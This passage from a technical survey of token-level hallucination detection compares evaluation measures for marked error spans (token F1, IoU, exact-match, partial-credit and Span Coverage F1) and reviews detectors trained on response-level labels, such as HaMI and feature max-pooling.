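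Smoothing also blurs boundaries and lowers scores. At $p = 0.993$, the five unsupported tokens of the ferry sentence all score between 0.13 and 0.14, so a threshold of 0.5 would mark nothing. The raw score falls from 0.8 at "passengers" to 0.1 at "each", but the smoothed score falls only from 0.13 to 0.08. The overall drop in scores doesn't affect average precision or the AUC, but anyone who displays highlights has to tune a new threshold. Furumai and colleagues also show a case in which smoothing merged several nearby errors into one long passage, including the correct text between them.

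Finally, the backward pass, a bidirectional network and a Viterbi path all need tokens that the model has not written yet, so none of these methods in full form can mark a token as it appears. A live system could use the forward pass alone. In the ferry sentence at $p = 0.9$, "forty" would then score 0.57 and raise an alarm at once, and "and" would still score 0.58. The first correct word after the error, "each", would score 0.41 instead of 0.13, because the forward pass needs evidence to leave a span as well as to enter one. Itkin's forward-only network had an AUC of 0.802 against 0.840 for the bidirectional one, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost without later tokens.

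## Measuring detection by token, by span and by response

To compare how well two detectors mark errors, an evaluator has to decide what to count. Suppose a 100-token answer contains five errors: an invented explanation of 20 tokens and four wrong dates of two tokens each. Detector A marks only the explanation, and detector B marks only the four dates.

Of the 100 tokens, 28 are wrong. A marks 20 of them and no correct ones, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 20/28, or 0.71. B's precision is also 1, but its recall is 8/28, or 0.29. F1 equals twice the number of correctly marked tokens divided by the sum of marked tokens and wrong tokens:

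$$F_1(A) = \frac{2 \times 20}{20 + 28} = 0.83, \qquad F_1(B) = \frac{2 \times 8}{8 + 28} = 0.44.$$

If we count spans, A finds one error of five and B finds four, and the same formula reverses the order:

$$F_1(A) = \frac{2 \times 1}{1 + 5} = 0.33, \qquad F_1(B) = \frac{2 \times 4}{4 + 5} = 0.89.$$

If we count responses, both detectors correctly flag an answer that contains an error, and they tie.

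### Counting tokens or characters

Token F1 weights each error by its length, so a false explanation ten times as long as a wrong date counts as much as ten wrong dates. In RAGTruth, single words make up 10.5% of the marked spans, but they account for only about 1% of the hallucinated words because the mean span has 9.4 words. A detector could miss every one-word error, including wrong years and names, and lose only about one percentage point of recall. Smoothing tends to make a detector miss these errors, so the token-level gains that Furumai and colleagues measured for smoothing could hide a loss on short spans.

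Intersection over union (IoU) divides the amount of text that both the detector and the annotator marked by the amount that at least one of them marked. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina et al., 2025) computes it over characters for PsiloQA, its collection of answers in 14 languages. Counting characters makes the score independent of how a model splits words into tokens, but gives long words more weight. Counted in tokens, the IoU on the constructed answer is 20/28 = 0.71 for A and 8/28 = 0.29 for B.

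On one fixed set of tokens, IoU and F1 always rank detectors alike. With $TP$ correctly marked tokens, $FP$ falsely marked ones and $FN$ missed ones,

$$J = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

F1 rises whenever the IoU, $J$, rises, so a detector that scores higher on one also scores higher on the other. Huang and Lane (2026) give this as a reason for choosing token F1 over IoU as the main measure for marked spans in *SHAM-Bench*. Their tables label the token F1 "span-level", and they also report F1 by sentence. The benchmark combines 6,461 examples from six human-annotated data sets and covers tasks from summarisation to translation.

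IoU and F1 can rank detectors differently when an evaluator scores each answer separately and averages the results. Suppose one detector has an IoU of 0.5 on both of two answers, and another has 1.0 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The second detector has the higher mean IoU, 0.55 against 0.50. The F1 scores are 0.67 on both answers for the first detector and 1.00 and 0.18 for the second, so the first has the higher mean F1, 0.67 against 0.59. Huang and Lane average over answers in this way, so their argument that the two measures should give similar rankings is reasonable, but similar rankings aren't guaranteed.

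Averaging F1 over answers also requires a rule for error-free answers, where F1 is zero divided by zero if the detector marks nothing. Huang and Lane's results imply that they score such an answer as 1. They prompted Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to list unsupported phrases, and it averaged 0.13 on error-free answers, or 0.67 when they let it reason first. An error-free answer can only score 0 or 1, so the model left 13% of these answers unmarked without reasoning and 67% with it. Under this rule, a detector that never marks anything scores 0.80 on a data set in which 80% of answers are error-free.

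Two evaluations of LettuceDetect on RAGTruth's question-answering part gave different scores. Yamada and Arase reported a character F1 of 0.64, and Huang and Lane a token F1 of 0.83. The way clean answers were scored probably explains much of the gap. Yamada and Arase's figure equals the harmonic mean of their overall precision and recall, which suggests that they pooled all characters, so a clean answer with nothing flagged added nothing to the score.

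### Rankings without a threshold

F1 and IoU need a threshold because they compare the tokens a probe marks with the tokens marked in the labels. Token AUC doesn't need one, but punctuation and function words inflate it because they are easy to classify.

Suppose a detector gives its 28 highest scores on the constructed answer to correct tokens, the next 28 to the wrong tokens and the lowest 44 to the remaining correct tokens. Each wrong token scores higher than 44 of the 72 correct ones, so the AUC is 44/72, or 0.61. If the answer had 900 more correct tokens, all scoring lower than the wrong ones, the AUC would rise to 944/972, or 0.97, but the 28 highest-scoring tokens would still all be correct. The per-token false positive rate from marking those 28 tokens would also improve, from 28/72 to 28/972.

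Average precision does not reward the additional tokens. Rykov and colleagues define it as

$$AP = \sum_n p(n)\,\Delta r(n),$$

where $p(n)$ is the precision among the $n$ highest-scoring items and $\Delta r(n)$ is the recall gained by adding the $n$th. Only correct tokens that score above some error lower it. In the example it is 0.32 before and after we add the 900 tokens. Chance level does change, from about 0.28 to 0.03, so average precision is comparable between detectors on the same data but not between data sets.

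AUC and average precision are still weighted by length. If we score the tokens A marks as 1 and all others as 0, and do the same for B, A has the higher AUC (0.86 against 0.64) and the higher average precision (0.79 against 0.49), as it did under token F1.

A method that ranks tokens well can also mark them poorly. Rykov and colleagues report both average precision and IoU on English answers. Their baseline uses only the probability the language model gave each token. They also test FActScore, which has GPT-4o split the answer into claims and check each one, and they convert its verdicts into token scores. FActScore had a higher average precision than the baseline, 62.4% against 59.4%, but a lower IoU, 25.8% against 45.7%.

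The 45.7% is itself suspicious, because three methods based on token probabilities had the same IoU in English to two decimal places, despite different average precisions (59.4%, 62.5% and 63.6%). Their IoUs also match in Finnish and in Hindi. The likely reason is that Rykov and colleagues tuned a threshold for each language, and the best threshold for all three methods marked practically the whole text. The IoU then equals the hallucinated share of the characters, whatever the method. In English that share would be about 46%, so marking everything would beat FActScore.

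### Deciding when a span counts as found

Computing span F1 for detectors A (0.33) and B (0.89) required no judgment about which spans matched, because both detectors marked each error they found from its first token to its last. When a detector's boundaries differ from the labeled ones, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding whether the two spans match.

The strictest rule for matching a predicted span to an annotated one is an exact match, in which both ends must agree, and the loosest counts any overlap. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports both alongside token F1 for a benchmark of errors planted in reviews of scientific papers. An intermediate rule, taken from object detection in images, counts a match if the intersection over union (IoU) of the two spans exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. When the IoU is above 0.5, more than half of each span lies inside the other, so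 no span can match two partners as long as the spans on each side don't overlap one another. With a threshold below 0.5, the evaluator has to add a rule for choosing between candidates.

Partial credit avoids a threshold altogether. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, take the share of each annotated span that the detector marked, and average these shares to get recall. They take the share of each predicted span that the annotators marked, and average those to get precision:

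$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{s \in A} \frac{|s \cap \text{all predicted tokens}|}{|s|}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{\hat{s} \in P} \frac{|\hat{s} \cap \text{all annotated tokens}|}{|\hat{s}|}.$$

$A$ is the set of annotated spans and $P$ is the set of predicted spans. A two-token date now counts as much as a 20-token explanation.

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) proposes Span Coverage F1. Its precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside an annotated span, and its recall is the share of annotated spans that contain at least one entire predicted span.

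Three more detectors for the constructed answer show how these rules differ. C finds all five errors but marks one extra token each time. D marks only one token inside each error. E marks the whole answer as one span.

| Detector | Token F1 | Token IoU | Exact match | Any overlap | IoU above 0.5 | Partial credit | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, long error only | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
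| B, four short errors only | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| C, one extra token per error | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0 |
| D, one token per error | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| E, the whole answer | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |

Token F1 gives B and E the same score, although every mark B makes is correct and E's marks don't show a reader where the errors are. Counting any overlap as a match gives E a perfect score, at least if one prediction may match several errors. Requiring an exact match gives C zero for a mistake that few readers would notice, and Span Coverage F1 also gives C zero because C's marks extend beyond the errors.

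D matters because the span-max term in Obeso and colleagues' loss can produce a similar probe. If that probe flags only one token per entity, its token F1 and IoU will be low even when it finds every error. Obeso and colleagues' entity-level AUC avoids this, but it relies on the annotator's spans.

Partial credit has its own weakness, because splitting a span can raise precision even when the marked tokens stay the same. If A also wrongly marks a correct two-token phrase, its precision is 1/2. If it then marks the long error as ten separate two-token pieces, its precision rises to 10/11. Thresholding produces fragments like these. On the ferry sentence, it returned "forty cars" and "sixty passengers" for one five-token error. These fragments score 0.89 under partial credit but zero under exact match and the IoU rule, because each covers only two of the five tokens.

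### The study that introduced partial credit

CH-Wang and colleagues' December 2023 paper is one of the earlier attempts to locate errors token by token from hidden states. Its probes read Llama-2-13B, an open model from that year, while the model summarised news articles, replied in a conversation based on a given sentence, or described a restaurant from a list of attributes. A hallucination here is again anything the supplied text doesn't support.

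Annotators had to mark the smallest stretch of text that would need to change to make the response faithful. Three of them marked every response, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two had included it. In the final labels, 28% of the summaries, 70% of the dialogue replies and 54% of the restaurant descriptions contained at least one error.

CH-Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of per-token probe. One is the linear probe described in the first section, and the other scores each token from an attention-weighted average of the response's hidden states up to that token, so it can use evidence from earlier tokens. To judge whole responses, they trained a separate pooling probe that averages over the whole response and learns from a single label for whether any token is hallucinated. They fitted a probe to each of the two sublayers in every layer and also combined these probes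 in an ensemble.

One baseline for the probes is a professional annotator who had studied the training data but had not worked on the labels. A second baseline flags items at random, at a rate tuned to give the best F1. The table shows results for the pooling ensembles, with partial-credit F1 for spans.

| Task | Response F1: random / expert / probe | Span F1: random / expert / probe |
|---|---|---|
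| News summaries | 0.43 / 0.55 / 0.75 | 0.31 / 0.40 / 0.55 |
| Dialogue replies | 0.79 / 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.71 / 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.56 / 0.56 |

The probe beats the expert on all three tasks when detection is measured by response. When it is measured by span, the probe wins on the summaries, ties on the restaurant data and loses on the dialogue. Some of the higher scores are only slightly better than chance. Random guessing scores 0.75 on spans in the dialogue data, where the guidelines told annotators to mark an entire reply if it was pure opinion. A probe that scores 0.81 there improves on guessing much less than one that scores 0.56 on the restaurant data.

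The comparison with the expert also favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labels from the same annotators whose majority vote defined the right answer. It may have learned their labelling habits as well as how to spot errors. It did poorly outside its own data. A response probe trained on summaries had an F1 of 0.06 on restaurant descriptions, against 0.86 for one trained on the same amount of restaurant data.

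Pooling over earlier tokens improved span detection only slightly. For the best single layer, it raised partial-credit F1 from 0.52 to 0.54 on summaries and from 0.77 to 0.79 on dialogue, and made no difference on restaurants. CH-Wang and colleagues also reran their probes on the states of the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and found no significant difference in detection, even though neither model had written the text.

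### Where people put the boundaries

CH-Wang and colleagues introduced partial credit because their annotators often disagreed about where errors began and ended. In one restaurant description, one annotator marked "high rated" and another only "high". The annotators usually agreed on which detail was wrong, but they agreed only moderately on whether a response contained any error, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.39 and 0.55, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

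If the reference is "high rated" and a detector marks only "high", token F1 is 0.67, exact match fails and Span Coverage F1 is 1. If the spans swap roles, token F1 is still 0.67, but Span Coverage F1 falls to 0. Belikova and Rykov intended this asymmetry. They argue that when annotators mark a region without claiming that it is the smallest possible one, an evaluator need not penalise a detector for marking a more specific phrase within it.

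To see how much the choice of measure matters, Belikova and Rykov used the English test set of Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition on locating hallucinations, whose organisers kept every annotator's marks. It has 154 answers with 1,665 sets of spans, about 11 per answer. They treated one annotator's marks as a detector's output and built the reference from all the other annotators' marks, using the characters marked by either a majority of them or at least one of them.

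The evaluation used six measures, the four familiar ones and two adapted from the detection of text in images, DetEval and CLEval, which allow for a detector that splits one region or merges several. DetEval normally requires a prediction to cover at least 80% of the reference and to have at least 40% of its own length inside the reference, and it gives 0.8 credit for accepted splits and merges. CLEval counts covered characters and subtracts one for each surplus match.

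| Measure | Against the majority | Against the union | Marks strictly inside the union | Partly overlapping marks | One character per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.664 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.551 | 0.031 |
| DetEval | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.281 | 0.406 | 0.014 |
| CLEval | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.605 | 0.650 | 0.057 |
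| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.347 | 1.000 |

A careful person scores 0.288 on an exact match against the majority of other people, so a detector with an exact span F1 of 0.3 on this data may be doing as well as a human. Switching the reference from majority to union changes only how generously it is drawn, yet this nearly doubles Span Coverage F1, because wider references contain more marks, and cuts DetEval by more than half. Character F1, character IoU and CLEval change much less, which is a good reason to use them when data sets follow different annotation styles.

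The last column tests the metrics on an artificial detector that marks a single character inside every annotated span. This detector covers only 3.1% of the annotated text but has a perfect Span Coverage F1, so Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 only alongside a measure of overlap such as character F1.

The case for the new measure depends on how often one annotator's marks are nested inside another's. Among 6,280 pairs of differing, non-empty annotations, 1,403 (22.3%) were nested and had the same number of spans. That is common enough to matter, but most disagreements take another form, and Span Coverage F1 was only 0.347 on partly overlapping marks. The experiment also compares people with one another rather than ranking detectors, so it does not show how often the choice of measure would change a leaderboard.

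Agreement can be higher when annotators have more information. Rykov and colleagues had three people check 100 English PsiloQA answers, following the general instructions written for GPT-4o, which had labeled the data set using the source passage and the correct answer. The average IoU between pairs of annotators was 76.8%, and GPT-4o's labels had an IoU of 71.0% with the union of the annotators' marks.

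Unlike Belikova and Rykov, Huang and Lane leave span boundaries unchanged. They use token F1 as their main measure, partly because systems that only list suspicious phrases give no scores from which to compute an AUC or average precision. Their error analysis shows that token F1 can understate how many annotated spans a system finds. GPT-5-mini, prompted to list hallucinated phrases, had an average token F1 of 0.498 over the six tasks, yet its marks overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 annotated spans, or 75%. Marks that were too long exceeded the annotated span by 23 words on average, and those that were too short fell short by 31.

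GPT-5.4 judged that 64% of the 2,524 spans GPT-5-mini missed entirely were annotation mistakes. No human checked these verdicts, and a model from the same company might overlook the same errors as GPT-5-mini. On the English Mu-SHROOM answers, GPT-5-mini's token F1 was 0.642, close to the character-level F1 of 0.653 that Belikova and Rykov found when comparing one person's labels with the majority's. The two figures count different units and may use different reference labels, but they suggest that token F1 has little room left to distinguish between good detectors on that set.

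Annotators also marked minimal spans in some of the source data sets and broad ones in others. Huang and Lane believe this doesn't affect the aggregate ranking of detectors, but they do not test it. A detector trained on short spans would be at a disadvantage wherever annotators marked whole clauses.

### Errors with no words to mark

Every measure of spans or tokens assumes that an error consists of words in the answer, but an error can also be an omission. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a data set of answers that a model writes after calling an external tool, such as a search engine or a database. One of its four error labels, "undergeneration", means that the answer leaves out something the user asked for and the tool returned.

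An omission has no span to mark, so if it is the only fault in an answer, token F1 counts flagging nothing as correct and any flagged token as a false alarm. The evaluator therefore needs a verdict on the whole response, but a detector may reach that verdict by relying on a shortcut such as answer length. In the first version of ToolHACE, length alone revealed two kinds of error, because answers with omissions were short and answers with unsupported additions were long. Ivanov and colleagues corrected this by adding counterparts that kept the same answer but changed the context so that the answer became faithful. A response-level probe that sums or maximises over tokens is sensitive to length, so it could easily exploit such a pattern in other data.

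Most of ToolHACE's errors come from deliberate edits to the answer or the tool's output, and the edit determines which words are wrong. This removes most disputes over where an error starts and ends. When ten people checked 500 examples, they typically agreed with the marked words in two of the error classes but differed over the type of error. However, planted errors may differ from those a model makes unprompted. CH-Wang and colleagues saw this in their data, where probes trained on planted errors reached a response F1 of 0.66 on real errors in summaries, against 0.75 for probes trained on real errors.

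### Choosing a measure for a use

When a system highlights suspicious phrases for a reader, each error should count once, whatever its length, and the highlight should cover roughly the right words. Partial credit meets both conditions. It is best to report its recall and precision separately, because missing a wrong date and highlighting a correct phrase harm the reader in different ways. Character F1 is a useful second figure because it reveals detectors that break their highlights into fragments or mark only one token per error. Used alone, it would favour detector A, which leaves four wrong dates unmarked.

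When marks are used to choose what a person or a search tool should fact-check, their exact extent hardly matters, since the checker will read the whole sentence anyway. The single-token marks of detector D are then as good as complete ones, and the weakness in Span Coverage F1 shown by the one-character test does no harm. The aim is to find as many errors as possible for a given effort. With five checks, detectors C and D lead to all five errors, B to four and A to one, while E gives the checker no place to start. A suitable measure is therefore the share of errors among the highest-ranked spans, or average precision with spans as the items. If the items were tokens, the checker would be sent to the long explanation repeatedly.

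A system that blocks whole responses does not need to locate the error, so it should be measured by recall over responses at a fixed false positive rate on clean responses of realistic length. Response F1 is a poor substitute because it depends on how common errors are, as the random baseline's 0.79 on the dialogue replies shows. Recall alone is no better, because a detector can flag a faulty answer based on a correct token. If stray high scores trigger an alarm in 63% of clean 1,000-token answers, they will also trigger one in about 63% of faulty answers of that length, even if the probe detects no errors. For a system that stops answers midway, the evaluation should also count the tokens the user sees before the alarm, which none of these measures includes.

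## Training on one label per response

A system that only has to pass or block whole responses can also learn from one label per response. These labels are much cheaper to collect than token labels, which require an annotator to find every error and mark where it begins and ends. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* rules out using its most accurate labelling models to produce training data in bulk because they cost too much to run. In most of this section, "hallucination" means a wrong answer to a question.

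Labels that are easy to collect can be too crude. *Grounding Probes* (2026) compares two training sets for response-level detectors on RAGTruth. One has 15,090 RAGTruth answers that people labelled with the source document at hand. The other has up to 428,619 answers to questions, labelled by their word overlap with a reference answer. Detectors trained on the smaller, human-labelled set had an AUC 0.16 to 0.24 higher. The two groups of detectors also differed in other ways, such as the layer they read, and a closer comparison gives a gap of 0.08 to 0.21.

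### One faulty token is enough

Multiple instance learning is the standard approach to labels of this kind. It treats each response as a bag of tokens and assumes that the response is faulty exactly when at least one of its tokens is. If $y_i$ is 1 for a faulty token and 0 for a sound one, the response label is

$$Y = \max_i y_i.$$

The label $Y$ gives much more information about individual tokens when the answer is sound than when it is faulty. If a 1,000-token answer is sound, we can label all 1,000 tokens correct from that single label, but if it is faulty, we know only that there is an error somewhere among them.

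The naive alternative is to copy the response label to every token and train an ordinary per-token probe. Because RAGTruth marks the hallucinated spans, we can estimate how many of these labels would be wrong. The counts in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* imply that about 125,000 of 2.3 million words, or 5.4%, are hallucinated. The counts in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) imply that about 43% of the answers contain an error. If faulty answers are as long as sound ones, copying labels about 990,000 words as hallucinated, and seven in eight of those labels are wrong. Faulty answers are probably longer on average, which would raise the share of wrong labels.

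A probe can still learn something from such labels. The average copied label is 1 for hallucinated words and about 0.40 for ordinary words, so a probe that could tell them apart perfectly would rank them correctly. Real probes can't do this perfectly, and training on copied labels also rewards them for detecting anything else that faulty answers have in common. In RAGTruth's training set, 69% of the texts written from data records contain an error, compared with 31% of the answers to questions and 31% of the summaries. A probe could therefore lower its loss by giving high scores to every word of a text written from data records, without detecting any errors.

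Any method trained on response labels can learn this shortcut. On the RAGTruth test set, flagging every data description and nothing else gives an AUC of 0.72. But detectors may not always learn it. In *Grounding Probes*, a probe that read only the position just before the answer, after the model had seen the whole task, scored about 0.52.

### Reading one fixed token

Many detectors read only one token per response, usually the last, so that each label belongs to a single hidden state. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best position depends on the model. On questions about film roles, the best single position for Mistral-7B was the first token of the answer. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the signal was strongest near the end, and using Mistral's best layer and token lowered the AUC for those two models by about 7 points.

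Bar-Shalom and colleagues instead trained a transformer on the hidden states of all layers and tokens, with one label per response. It beat the best earlier method in 14 of 15 combinations of model and data set, by 0.5 to 7 points. This suggests that a model can learn from several positions using only response labels. The transformer doesn't give each token a score, however.

A probe trained on the last token isn't a good per-token probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fits a direction to last-token states, scores every token with it, and keeps the maximum. This gave a lower AUC than scoring only the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. The study did not test a direction fitted to all token positions, so the loss may come entirely from training on last tokens and then scoring every token.

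### Choosing the tokens during training

HaMI, the detector of Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, uses the aggregation rule during training. A small network with one hidden layer gives every token a score between 0 and 1. For an answer of $l$ tokens, HaMI selects the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, where

$$k = \lfloor 0.1 \times l \rfloor + 1,$$

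and averages their scores. Let $s^+$ be this average for a faulty answer and $s^-$ the average for a sound one. The main part of the loss is

$$L = 1 - s^+ + s^-.$$

The loss reaches 0 when the top $k$ tokens score 1 in the faulty answer and 0 in the sound one. Each training step therefore raises the top $k$ scores in faulty answers and lowers those in sound ones. Tokens outside the top $k$ don't contribute to the update.

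The Curie sentence from the first section shows how this can locate an error. It has ten tokens, so $k = 2$. The top two are "71" at 0.95 and "Warsaw" at 0.73, which gives $s^+ = 0.842$. Suppose the sound answer is the same sentence with "1867", and its top two tokens are "Warsaw" at 0.73 and "18" at 0.50, so $s^- = 0.616$. The loss is 0.774. Training raises the scores of "71" and "Warsaw" in the first sentence and lowers the scores of "Warsaw" and "18" in the second.

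The two sentences are identical up to and including "18", so "Warsaw" and "18" have the same hidden states in both. The two pushes on "Warsaw" cancel exactly. "18" moves down and "71" moves up, as strict token labels would have taught the network. Real training data rarely contain such close pairs, because the sound and faulty answers usually respond to different questions. Collecting several answers to each question would provide more.

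HaMI's second loss term, $(f(h_i) - f(h_{i-1}))^2$, where $f$ is the scoring network, penalises differences between the scores of neighbouring tokens. A single token with a score of 1 between tokens that score 0 incurs a penalty of 2. If the token on each side scores 0.5 instead, the penalty falls to 1. The term therefore spreads a high score over the surrounding tokens, and Niu and colleagues note that the selected tokens can be anywhere near the wrong answer.

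Performance was stable in their ablation tests when they varied the fraction that sets $k$ from 0, which takes only the highest-scoring token, to 0.2. However, the answers in those tests averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so the default setting picked about two. On a 1,000-token answer it would pick 101, and a top-10% mean dilutes a five-token error, as calculated earlier.

### Weighting by agreement among samples

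HaMI has an optional extra signal. The system samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. The share $P$ of samples that agree with the answer under test then scales each of its hidden states:

$$h' = (1 + \lambda P)\,h,$$

with $\lambda = 1$ by default. If four of six samples agree, $P$ is 0.67 and every number in every hidden state grows by 67%. The factor is the same for all tokens in an answer, so it carries no information about where an error is.

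Weighting raised the average AUC over four sets of short questions by 2.0 to 3.3 points, depending on the model. Generating and comparing the samples took about 7.6 seconds per question for Llama-3.1-8B and 46 seconds for Llama-3.3-70B. A variant that needs less compute uses the perplexity of the single answer, which measures how improbable the answer was under the model. It raised the AUC by 0.4 to 1.8 points in the four cases Niu and colleagues report.

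Fujikawa and Sato explain why a uniform factor can help. In a trained network, scaling the hidden states lowers the logits of all answers, but it lowers sound answers' logits more, partly because samples agree more often when the answer is right. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, scaling lowered the logit by an average of 17.5 for sound answers and 6.5 for faulty ones. This increases the margin (the logit's distance from 0 on the correct side) for sound answers and decreases it for faulty ones. The average margin rises if there are more than $6.5/17.5 = 0.37$ sound answers for each faulty one, and this training set had 2.9.

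On long answers the weighting made almost no difference. At the 1,024-token limit on LongFact, the AUC with and without it was 0.815 and 0.818 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.714 and 0.716 for Mistral-Nemo-12B, and 0.784 and 0.783 for Llama-3.3-70B. A shortage of sound answers might explain this for the 8B model, but the other two had more than ten sound answers for each faulty one. A more likely reason is that two answers of a thousand tokens almost never agree on every claim, so the share of agreeing samples is low for sound and faulty answers alike.

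### Taking the maximum of each feature

Fujikawa and Sato (May 2026, since revised) pool learned features instead of token scores. For token $i$, a learned matrix $W$ turns the hidden state into 256 features, and the detector sets negative values to 0. It then keeps the largest value of each feature $j$ across all tokens and applies one linear layer:

$$u_i = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h_i), \qquad v_j = \max_i\,(u_i)_j, \qquad z = w \cdot v.$$

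Different features can reach their maximum at different tokens. If one feature responds to improbable dates and another to improbable places, an answer with a doubtful date in its first sentence and a doubtful city in its last can score high on both. A detector that takes the maximum token score uses only the more suspicious of the two.

Varying the number of features in the network shows what the extra ones contribute. With one feature, the detector is a linear per-token probe whose scores are clipped at 0, and the maximum score decides the verdict. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.833 with one feature, 0.866 with two, 0.917 with 16 and 0.924 with 256. On the other three question sets, going from one feature to 256 raised the AUC by 4 to 7 points.

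The disadvantage is that tokens no longer have their own scores. We could feed the detector each token as if it were a whole answer, but the maximum of those scores would not be the response score. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which introduced RAGLens, also takes each feature's maximum over the tokens, but it uses sparse-autoencoder features and keeps those most informative about the response label. A reviewer can then check the tokens where these features peaked in a flagged answer.

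### Why averaging weakens the training signal

Fujikawa and Sato also prove that a response label changes the network more under max pooling than under mean pooling when the evidence is sparse. Suppose a feature has the value 2 on five tokens of a 1,000-token answer and 0 on the rest. The gradient for the feature's weight in the final layer is proportional to the feature's pooled value, which is 2 under the maximum and $5 \times 2 / 1{,}000 = 0.01$ under the mean, a ratio of 200. The theorem uses squared gradients, so the ratio becomes 40,000. For a 50-token answer with the same five tokens, the squared ratio would be 100.

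In general, for a faulty answer of $T$ tokens in which no feature is active on more than $s$ of them,

$$\frac{\|\nabla_\theta z^{\max}\|^2}{\|\nabla_\theta z^{\text{mean}}\|^2} \;\geq\; c\left(\frac{T}{s}\right)^2.$$

Here $\theta$ denotes all the detector's weights, and $c$ is a constant that depends on how much the active values vary. If these values are all within a factor of four of one another, $c$ is 1/16 and the guaranteed ratio in the 1,000-token example is 2,500.

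The squared gradient matters because it determines how much an answer's margin grows after a small training step on that answer alone. Fujikawa and Sato point out that this doesn't establish that a detector trained on many answers learns faster. They also trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients. If every answer is equally long and the gradients are all 200 times too small, Adam largely makes up for it. The dilution that remains is that a long answer changes the weights less than a short one.

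The theorem also assumes that each feature is exactly 0 on every uninformative token. If the feature in the example were 0.1 on the other 995 tokens, the mean would be 0.11 instead of 0.01 and the squared ratio would fall from 40,000 to about 330. Most of the mean's gradient would then come from ordinary text, so the gradient's larger size would be no advantage.

### Results on short and long answers

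Fujikawa and Sato tested their detector and reran HaMI on the same data with the same labels. The table shows the AUC for judging whole answers. The short-answer columns average the results on four question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ), and the long-answer columns are for LongFact with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| Method | Short, Llama 8B | Short, Mistral 12B | Short, Llama 70B | Long, Llama 8B | Long, Mistral 12B | Long, Llama 70B |
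|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.889 | 0.748 | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| HaMI | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.818 | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| HaMI with agreement weighting | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Mean of each feature | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.851 | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.788 |

On short answers, the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and question set, by an average of 1.5 to 2.1 points depending on the model. A gain this small is consistent with the theorem for answers that average 6 to 35 tokens. Unweighted HaMI did no better than the last-token probe on the 8B model and worse on the 70B model.

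Niu and colleagues found that selecting tokens scored about 2 points higher than using the last token. They seem to have used agreement weighting throughout this comparison, because their last-token result on SQuAD (0.804) is higher than unweighted HaMI's (0.783). With only about 400 test answers per set, a 2-point difference could also be due to chance. The evidence that selecting tokens helps on short answers is therefore weak.

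Whether the network is applied before or after pooling matters much more for max pooling than for mean pooling. When Fujikawa and Sato pooled the raw hidden states and then applied the network, max pooling did worse than mean pooling in nine of the twelve settings. Computing the features first improved max pooling by 0.7 to 5.7 points but changed mean pooling by at most 0.2. A single coordinate of a hidden state usually has no meaning on its own, so taking the maximum of each coordinate combines values from different tokens into a vector that describes none of them. A learned feature combines the coordinates of one token before the maximum is taken.

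Results on other features fit this explanation. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) feeds a classifier with the entropy of each attention head, a measure of how widely the head spreads its attention over the text. These entropies were not trained to respond to errors, and averaging them over tokens was the best or tied for best method, with the maximum within about 0.02 AUC. Bar-Shalom and colleagues take the maximum of raw hidden states across neighbouring layers to save memory, and list the possible loss of signal as a limitation.

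On long answers, the maximum's lead over the mean depends on the model, as the earlier comparison of lengths showed. For Llama-3.3-70B, the maximum only matched HaMI, even though HaMI averaged roughly a hundred tokens per answer. Every method that used all the tokens beat the last-token probe, which supports reading all of a long answer.

The two larger models produced very few answers labelled as hallucinated. Mistral had 69 in a training set of 986, about twice as many as the 70B model. The 70B model's test set contained 75, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.03 for its AUC. The true error is larger because up to five of the answers respond to the same question. For Mistral, the maximum beat the mean by 12 points, which is too large a gap to be chance. The 5-point gap for the 70B model could be chance, and the difference between the maximum and HaMI on that model is negligible.

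### When nearly every long answer contains an error

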